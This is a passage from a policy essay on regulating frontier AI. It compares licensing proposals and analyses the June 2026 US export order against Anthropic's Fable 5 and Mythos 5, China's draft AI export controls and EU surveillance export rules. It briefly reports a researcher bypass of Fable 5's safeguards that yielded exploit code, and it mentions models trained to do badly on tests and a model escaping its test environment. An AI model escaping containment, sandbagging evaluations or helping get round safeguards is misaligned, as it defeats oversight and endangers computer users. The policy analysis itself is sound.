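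Private bodies can hire experts and update standards faster than a ministry. But developers would look for the certifier with the weakest requirements, and victims of misuse, who have the most reason to object, would lose the right to sue the developer. A company confident that nobody would sue it could also ignore the scheme.

| | June order and practice | FRONTIER Act emergency order | OpenAI's blueprint | Private certification |
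|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Imminent catastrophic risk | Public release of one of the most capable models | The developer chooses to join |
| Who decides | The NSA director on coverage; no official named for release | The Secretary of Commerce | The developer, after a federal evaluation | A private body with a government licence |
| Standard | None published | The bill's definition of catastrophic risk | None for release, only recommendations | The private body's own standards |
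| Deadline | Up to 30 days before partners get access; none for public release | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Set by law, with release allowed if CAISI is late | None |
| Appeal | None | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | None needed, since CAISI cannot block a release | The developer can try another certifier |
| Penalty | None in the order | Up to $10 million a day, or prison | For breaking safety, disclosure or reporting duties | Loss of protection from lawsuits |

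### What has happened to the bills

Congress has moved slowly. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide the institution that OpenAI's blueprint needs, but not the compulsory evaluations. Subramanyam hoped that a committee would take up the FRONTIER Act in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

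Senate negotiators worked on a stronger measure that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). This was the closest Congress came in 2026 to giving the government a true power of refusal. Hawley and Blumenthal meanwhile pressed for a vote on their own bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation.

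By 29 September the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

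### What the states require

California was the first state to regulate frontier developers. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

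New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's law in most respects but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. OpenAI considers that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 share requirements.

None of these rules amounts to licensing, because a developer that publishes its plan and its report can release the model the same day, without waiting for a state official to read them. The state can punish a developer that misleads the public or breaks its own plan, but it cannot block a model's release because the plan is weak. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it left the developer to judge that risk. The final version dropped the ban.

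These laws may not last, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over disclosure, audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan limited its override of state laws to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the override in the July bill has no end date. The bill would still let states regulate how their own governments buy and use AI. If the benefits agency were in Illinois, the state could still require a licence for the claims application, but might no longer be able to demand safety reports from the model's developer.

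### Capture by the companies

The risk that large companies will shape a licensing system to suit themselves is greater for frontier models than for benefits software, because few organisations understand the technology and most of those that do also sell it. High licensing thresholds spare small developers the cost, but they don't stop the largest companies from influencing their own examiners.

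The FRONTIER Act requires licensed auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. A government watchdog would report on the market every year. But each developer would still choose and pay its own auditor. If six very large developers shared three auditors equally, each auditor would get about half its income from each of two clients. An auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe, which is a good reason to be strict, but injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct. It would be safer for the government to assign auditors and collect their fees from developers.

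### Secrecy and political favour

The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do badly on them and avoid review, and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for review, so the government could publish which kinds of model it reviews, how long reviews take, who decides, and which releases it has asked a developer to delay.

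The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of what secrecy allows. The administration could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart, or it could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The think tank concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it is concerned that outsiders could not tell whether such decisions were legitimate.

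It asks Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote by Congress to overturn a decision. The FRONTIER Act contains the first two in part. The Secretary would have to inform congressional committees of any emergency order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. The Act has no special procedure for Congress to overturn an order.

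The bill also leaves the decision to a member of the president's cabinet. The Secretary must consult the department's official for AI security but may ignore the advice. This requirement is a weak defence against favouritism, especially during the 45 days when the courts can do little. An independent commission would be better placed to refuse a president's request. If a commission would be too slow to make the initial decision, it could at least be required to confirm an order within a week. OpenAI's blueprint avoids the problem because CAISI could not block anyone, but this also leaves nobody in government able to stop a dangerous release.

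### No agreed standard of safety

An examiner can test the claims application by counting wrongful refusals and comparing the total with a limit. For frontier models, experts have not agreed on what to count or where to set the limit. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

A hypothetical model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model clearly fails. Two competent auditors could disagree that much about the chance, because no such disaster has happened and they have no past cases to estimate from.

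Proposals differ on who should set requirements for developers and when. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' risk plans and for assessments, and would require them to review the risk plan requirements every year. OpenAI's proposal would build up CAISI's expertise before making evaluations compulsory, and would ask developers to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. Under private certification, each certifier would write its own standard. The government could then compare several, though a weak standard might be discovered only after an accident.

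Uncertainty this large is a strong argument against requiring developers to prove that every frontier model is safe, since an honest examiner could neither pass nor fail most of them. It is a weaker argument against letting officials suspend a model temporarily. They do not need an accepted standard of safety to suspend a model that has just broken out of its test environment, as long as the developer can quickly challenge the evidence before an independent reviewer.

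## Export licences for powerful AI models

A developer that has passed every safety review may still need an export licence before people abroad can use its model. Lawmakers designed export controls for goods and technical plans, so officials have to work out what a company is exporting when a foreign user asks its model a question and gets an answer. In June 2026 the US government treated that exchange as an export, and the public lost access to one of the world's most capable models for almost three weeks.

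### How the rules reach software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US Export Administration Regulations. These cover software and technical information as well as goods, so a company can break them by emailing a file. They also apply when a foreign recipient passes an item on to another country (a reexport) or to someone else in the same country (an in-country transfer).

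A deemed export takes place inside the United States, but the law treats it as an export to another country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this is the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Californian company that gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa therefore counts as exporting it to Canada.

BIS usually imposes a licence requirement through a control list. Each entry describes a kind of item, and whether an export needs a licence depends on the entry, the destination, the recipient and the use. Companies can look up a product on the list before they sell it. BIS can also use a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

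Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department can therefore impose the licence requirement alone. But the other three departments review licence applications, so a company that applies may have to satisfy all four departments.

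The government can send a letter quickly, without having to reveal to attackers which weakness worries it. However, competitors cannot tell whether their own models are next.

### Using a model and possessing it

| | What the foreign user receives | Position in US law | Whether a state can enforce a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers to questions | Disputed. BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export before June 2026 | Easily against everyone, but poorly against foreigners alone |
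| Transferred weights | A private copy of the model | Probably a release of technology, but no entry on the control list covers it | Yes, if the state knows the sender and recipient, though it cannot recall a copy |
| Published weights | A copy that anyone can download | Generally exempt | Hardly at all after publication |

In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which implies that its sponsors think BIS does not yet have that authority.

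The best argument for treating access as an export is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. That argument will weaken if distillation becomes easy. Even then, distillation would justify limits on suspicious bulk users, not on a benefits agency that sends 800 disability claims a day.

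Weights are a simpler case, because whoever has them has the whole model. The US government abandoned a rule that would have put weights on the export control list, so a US developer can normally send unpublished weights to an allied government without a licence, unless US officials have told it by letter that it needs one. Sanctions and restrictions on military users still apply.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

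Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

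At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

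Anthropic then tested whether older and weaker models could do what the Amazon report described. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same demonstration, even its small model Haiku 4.5.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic kept negotiating over its other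 domestic and foreign partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also made four commitments to the government:

- to give official testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models
- to warn the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
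- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work with other companies on a voluntary security standard

The order's effect here is hard to judge, because Anthropic describes these commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint work.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An agency whose programmers used Fable 5 would therefore have got back a slightly different product.

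### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it novel to treat a model or access to it as something these laws control, and finds no precedent for using such grounds against every foreign person worldwide. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

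The exemption for published software might also have helped Anthropic, because millions of people could use Fable 5. However, this defence is hard to reconcile with the company's better one, that a user who reads an answer has not received the model. If so, Anthropic has not published the model by letting the public ask it questions.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower basis, which the Harvard Law Review essay discusses. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item, such as a weapon part. This reading would let BIS restrict dangerous answers without restricting the model, but Lutnick's letter applied to whole models.

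### How rare the ability was

An export ban denies an adversary something only if the adversary cannot get it elsewhere. The behaviour in the Amazon report clearly did not meet this condition, because a Chinese model could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but outsiders could repeat the test because the models it named were publicly available.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. That ability was rare in June, but few people had access to Mythos 5 even before the order.

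The government's case must therefore be that the bypass was a sign that somebody would soon get Mythos-level help from Fable 5. That fear had some basis. Anthropic admits that perfect resistance to such bypasses is probably impossible, and expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though no tester had done so by 30 June. Anthropic also argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses.

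Governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same, and probably on the second. If BIS had used a scale like this, it would have had to justify a worldwide ban on grounds other than the reported behaviour.

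*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government's retreat showed how hard it is to maintain a ban while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That difficulty may have played a part, but Lutnick gave a different official explanation. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

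### Whether foreign users add danger

American and foreign criminals can use the same model to attack a hospital. The main reason to treat foreigners differently is that US police can arrest an American attacker, while a foreign government may protect its hackers or employ them. Foreign laboratories might also copy a model's abilities for their countries' armed forces.

These reasons apply strongly to intelligence services in a few hostile states but hardly at all to a benefits office in an allied country. They also do not apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have worked on the safeguards in question. Lutnick exempted those employees after two weeks, which suggests the original ban was broader than the danger required.

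A narrower control was possible because BIS already sorts countries into groups and can name particular companies. A ban on users in arms-embargoed countries would not have affected the benefits agency's work. But hostile users could have evaded it by connecting through another country or using someone else's account, so a narrow ban is useful only if a developer can enforce it.

### Enforcing a ban by nationality

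A developer of a hosted model can obey a total ban within hours, as Anthropic showed. A ban on use by foreigners is much harder to obey, because an internet address indicates only roughly where a user is and does not distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American there.

This is harder still when people use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business may have built a model into internal tools, sales platforms or automated agents. If foreign staff can use those tools, the business may be making deemed exports without knowing it. With the claims application, the developer sees requests from the vendor and cannot tell who the officials are.

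With several months' notice, a developer could ask users for identity documents or require business customers to vouch for their staff, much as banks do. Such checks are practical for a model like Mythos 5, which has a short list of approved organisations. But applying a nationality rule to a model used by the general public would mean either a total ban or checking everyone's papers. The developer would then hold passport data on an enormous number of people, most of whom pose no risk, and thieves would have a new reason to attack it.

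### What the order gained and what it cost

The order gave the government 18 days to strengthen its defences. It may also have helped produce a better classifier, though one that blocks more requests. Kessler told Congress that, because of the order, companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of a model if its developer does not follow the review process in the June executive order. That knowledge benefits the government, and Kessler's statement is stronger evidence than OpenAI's behaviour that the voluntary review comes with a threat.

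None of this shows that a worldwide ban was necessary. The government has not published the evaluation behind the order. Kessler said only that the order was based on a risk assessment, and that CAISI, the federal body that tests models, carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

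The order also stopped people from using Mythos 5 for defence. Glasswing partners had been using the model to find flaws in their own software, and for two weeks even the American partners could not do so. If the aim was to harden US systems, this was a serious setback. Axios reported that allies around the world had also lost cyber capabilities, and the approvals of 26 June restored access only to American organisations.

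The order probably did little immediate damage to public services, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few agencies could have come to depend on it. An order against an established model would be far more harmful. If the claims application had used such a model and lost it from 12 June to 1 July, the benefits agency's 21 officials would have had to read each file in full. They could have decided about 1,600 of the roughly 9,600 claims received in those 12 working days, leaving about 8,000 people waiting unless the vendor switched to an untested model.

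The longer-term harm is harder to measure. Foreign governments saw that the United States could shut off an American model on a Friday evening without publicly explaining why. Some of them will now be more willing to buy Chinese models or run open-weight ones, which would reduce American influence over the users that export controls are meant to reach.

On the evidence so far, the order was a poor use of export control. A short ban would be easier to justify for a model whose safeguards had demonstrably failed to contain its rare abilities, especially if the ban applied only to particular hostile states, had an end date, and exempted existing uses in hospitals and benefits offices.

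### The diffusion rule

The United States wrote a rule for model exports before it turned to a private letter. The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, in its last week. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped how many some countries could buy. It would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation".

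The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal the diffusion rule until 19 November 2026. The repealing document, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the rule had "never been enforced", so nobody knows whether it would have kept model weights away from hostile states or simply delayed sales to friendly ones.

One advantage of the rule was that developers could read the threshold before finishing a model, and foreign governments could find out in advance how it would treat their countries. Another was that it controlled the part of a model that is easiest to define as an export. But the rule did not cover hosted access, so it would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 online, however capable the model was.

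### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wants to prevent misuse, such as AI-written malware that attacks infrastructure, and says the revision is not aimed at any particular country.

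According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would require developers to get a licence to export the core technology of any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The ranking condition is awkward because a model's export could start or stop needing a licence when a foreign competitor releases a new model.

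Exports banned outright would include models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and high-performing AI agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ban on government agents would affect public services abroad, since ministries in other countries could not buy a powerful agent that a Chinese company had designed mainly for China's own central government functions.

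Online software services and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces are exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a company transfers ownership, licenses its technology to a foreign firm, or installs a restricted model on computers abroad. 荣 links this focus to Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026.

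China's draft is nearly the reverse of the June order. A benefits agency could send claimants' medical records to a large model hosted in China without a Chinese licence. If it kept the records at home and ran an unpublished Chinese model on its own servers, the developer would need one. The draft therefore makes the safer arrangement for the agency harder to get. The exemption does not guarantee access to hosted models either. AsiaOne notes that by July officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

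| | US letter, June 2026 | US diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Two named models | Unpublished models above 10²⁶ operations | Models above a threshold for computing, size or ranking, or trained on sensitive data |
| Hosted access | Needs a licence | Not covered | Exempt |
| Unpublished weights sent abroad | Need a licence | Need a licence, depending on the recipient | Need a licence, or banned |
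| Published weights | Not relevant, as neither model had them | Exempt | Exempt if already public |
| Notice to companies | None | Published before it was due to apply | Public consultation, but registration from the first day |
| Status in early December 2026 | Withdrawn on 30 June | Never enforced, formally repealed in November | Consultation closed on 15 November, with no final list reported |

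Although the Chinese list is still a draft, exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the ministry published it.

### Controlling open weights

Both countries exempt weights that are already public, because nobody can recall them and a licence requirement would restrict only those who chose to obey it. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed China's size threshold, but 荣 expects their open versions to be exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the global top ten but would also be exempt because its weights are public. The controls would cover ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion weights.

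The Chinese exemption may not cover the next generation of models. The ministry said it applies to technology already in the public domain, and separately promised simplified licences for open-source exports. If a company needs one of those licences before it publishes a new model, the state could refuse to grant it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded in August that the government had not settled how to balance openness and control, and the draft does not resolve the question.

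A US ban on publishing model weights would raise a constitutional problem because weights may count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whether or not they do. In practice, this would mean the usual protections of a formal licence, which the June order lacked. Even a lawful US ban would not affect developers in Hangzhou or Paris.

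In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Controls might still slow competitors. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks they can work, but only if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are the most obvious of these, because a large model is useless without hardware to run it, and hardware is physically shipped across borders.

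The BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. This lets BIS use its power over the chips to restrict their remote use, without claiming that remote use is an export.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Suppose the benefits agency is in Brazil and wants to run an open-weight model on its own new servers, so that no foreign company can switch it off. It can download the weights without permission, but its supplier needs an American licence for the chips. An American cloud company could bring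 the same chips into Brazil without a licence and rent them to the agency, but the American government could later order that company to stop.

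## Export rules for AI used to watch and govern people

Governments control exports of powerful models mainly to protect themselves and their allies. Other rules are meant to protect people in the buying country from their own government. The two sets of rules overlap very little, because a system that helps a distant government find protesters may not endanger the country that exports it.

### EU rules on surveillance exports

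The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence for the items on its control list, which include equipment that intercepts phone traffic, software that breaks into phones, and systems that analyse internet traffic across a whole country.

Article 5 extends the rules to surveillance tools that are not on the list, but only if they are "cyber-surveillance items". The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain the definition. The item must be "specially designed" for watching people covertly, and it must do so by gathering or analysing data from computer or telecommunications systems. Article 5 can then apply in two ways:

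- The national authority tells the exporter that the buyer intends, or may intend, to use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The exporter then needs a licence.
- The exporter learns from its own checks that the buyer intends such a use. It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

The exporter's own duty begins only with positive knowledge of misuse, and the possibility of misuse is not enough. But a company cannot avoid the duty by not asking questions, because it must check the product, the buyer and the destination. Warning signs include earlier misuse of a similar product and a buyer with ties to a government that has a record of repression.

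"Specially designed" means that covert surveillance was the product's main purpose, though not necessarily its only one. Ordinary video cameras in public places therefore fall outside the definition. Software that recognises faces in stored video may fall within it, as may a complete system that combines cameras with AI. An exporter that ships only the cameras, leaving the buyer to get the software elsewhere, would not normally need a licence under Article 5. A government that puts up signs about its face recognition could also argue that the surveillance is not covert, although people who attend a protest there would still be subject to it.

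When a member state decides on an export licence, it must consider the destination's human-rights record. It should refuse the licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the export for internal repression (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

EU member states rarely refuse to license exports of cyber-surveillance items. In 2024, they granted 293 licences and refused 13, about 4% of decisions, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They had refused 20 the year before. Companies may not apply for sales they expect officials to block, so the low refusal rate does not prove that officials are lenient. But Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) concludes that the EU has failed to prevent exports to governments known for spying on activists and journalists. It describes sales of interception systems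 and phone-hacking software from countries including Bulgaria and Poland to Azerbaijan, Rwanda and others.

Outsiders cannot easily check the licensing record. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for export data and heard back from about half, Quartz (2026) reports. The European Commission's annual reporting rules also separate the type of technology from the destination, which Human Rights Watch criticises in Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. Readers can learn that companies made 233 applications to export interception systems in 2024, but not which countries the systems were meant for. *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review* (Yang, 2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing its export policy, including the surveillance controls.

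### Banned at home, legal to export

The AI Act does not fill these gaps. It bans some practices, such as building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also bans social scoring, in which an authority treats people badly because of their behaviour in an unrelated part of life. But the bans apply only to selling, putting into service or using such systems in the EU. A company in Paris may therefore build a social scoring system that no EU authority could lawfully use, and sell it to a government elsewhere.

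In 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the AI Act's bans to EU companies that sell prohibited systems abroad, but the final Act leaves this out. The omission is hard to defend, because the EU banned these practices to protect fundamental rights, and people outside the EU can suffer the same harm. The authorities that license dual-use exports already judge foreign governments, so any inexperience among AI regulators in doing so is a weak reason for the omission.

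### US lists and licence reviews

The United States relies more on naming buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public security bodies, and the other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. BIS also uses the list for security aims. In its November 2026 chip rule, it threatened to list foreign firms that help others evade the controls.

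A listing restricts what an organisation can buy from the United States, but it does not generally stop Hikvision from selling its own cameras to the government of a third country.

BIS also considers human rights when it reviews licence applications. It has long done this for police equipment, and in 2020 it extended the practice to most other controlled items. But officials can review a sale only if it needs a licence, and most ordinary software does not.

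### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They began with 1,300 sources from a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report and confirmed that 313 described a real export deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report, and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had the most deals with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

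The table shows the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies.

| Imports per country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All surveillance AI deals | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Deals with Chinese exporters | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Deals with US exporters | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| "Smart city" deals, from all exporters | 14.7 | 6.4 |

Mature democracies therefore bought about twice as much. But they are richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 other groups of advanced products. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the two traded each product at all, and adjusted for distance and the size of both economies.

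Measured this way, weak democracies and autocracies were about 3 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI than expected from their other purchases, a small difference. The difference was much larger for China, whose surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to these governments than to mature democracies, compared with its other advanced exports. The standard error implies a wide range for that estimate, from about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern.

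Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater political unrest. This pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in imports of other advanced Chinese products. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other political institutions.

This is good evidence that governments facing unrest seek out the technology, but it does not show how they used it. A government that buys cameras during a crisis may also be arresting opponents and closing newspapers, so the decline might have happened without the cameras. The data come from public announcements, so they miss secret sales, and they include the value of only about 5% of deals. American companies might be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, although the results barely change when Beraja and colleagues exclude the United States from the comparison.

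The category is also broad. It includes a security system that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and such a system is very different from a police database of faces. The data also don't measure trade in benefits software, which governments can use against their opponents too.

### Governments that promote exports

The US government promotes AI exports as well as reviewing them for risk. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created a programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each package to have five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security, and applications for particular uses. It gives "government administration" as an example of such a use.

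Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 successful groups in November 2026. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) American diplomats will offer foreign governments a menu of the groups' packages. The companies can get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal.

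The published conditions are mostly about security and national origin. Companies from hostile states may not join, American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and applicants must describe their privacy and security measures. Officials consider the end use and end user as part of "national security posture". The criteria contain no human-rights test, and a group can be approved for the menu before it has any buyer. Approval does not guarantee an export licence, but most benefits software doesn't need one, so the licensing requirement protects few claimants.

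*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the AI exports programme as economic statecraft, rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The programme could also help protect people in the buying country. The government could ask for a human-rights assessment of each public-sector sale in return for the diplomatic help and access to finance it offers.

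Chinese companies sell complete city surveillance systems, often under names such as "safe city" or "smart city". One example is Huawei's 2015 "Safe City" project in Laos. Beraja and colleagues count 158 Chinese smart city deals, and Germany comes second with 124. China's export control law directs officials to consider national security, the end user and the end use, but does not list human rights among these factors. The draft controls of October 2026 would not add a human rights test, and an ordinary camera network would probably not meet their thresholds for large models.

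A supplier can also contribute to misuse after delivery. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents; Huawei denied this. A licence that covers only the original shipment gives the exporting state little control over such help.

### A fraud score that finds protesters

Suppose the vendor of the claims application adds a fraud score and offers the product to the welfare ministry of a country with 2 million benefit recipients. The score combines facts such as undeclared income and shared bank accounts. The ministry can add new facts and change how much each one counts, which any agency with its own benefit rules would need to do. Each month, investigators check the 10,000 recipients with the highest scores, and the ministry stops their payments during the check.

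The ministry then loads a police list of 10,000 recipients who attended protests. It labels the list "risk factor 17" and gives it enough weight to push everyone on it to the top. All 10,000 lose their payments that month, compared with about 50 if protesters were as likely to face a check as anyone else. The software is working as the vendor designed it, and every letter mentions only suspected fraud.

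| Rule | Effect on the standard product | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU control list | No licence needed | Adding phone interception or another listed tool |
| Article 5 of the Dual-Use Regulation | Probably no licence, because the main purpose is running benefits | A custom version designed mainly to track opponents covertly |
| US Entity List | No licence, unless the ministry is on the list | A listed police body as the buyer or the real user |
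| US human-rights review | None, because the sale needs no licence | A licence requirement for some other reason |
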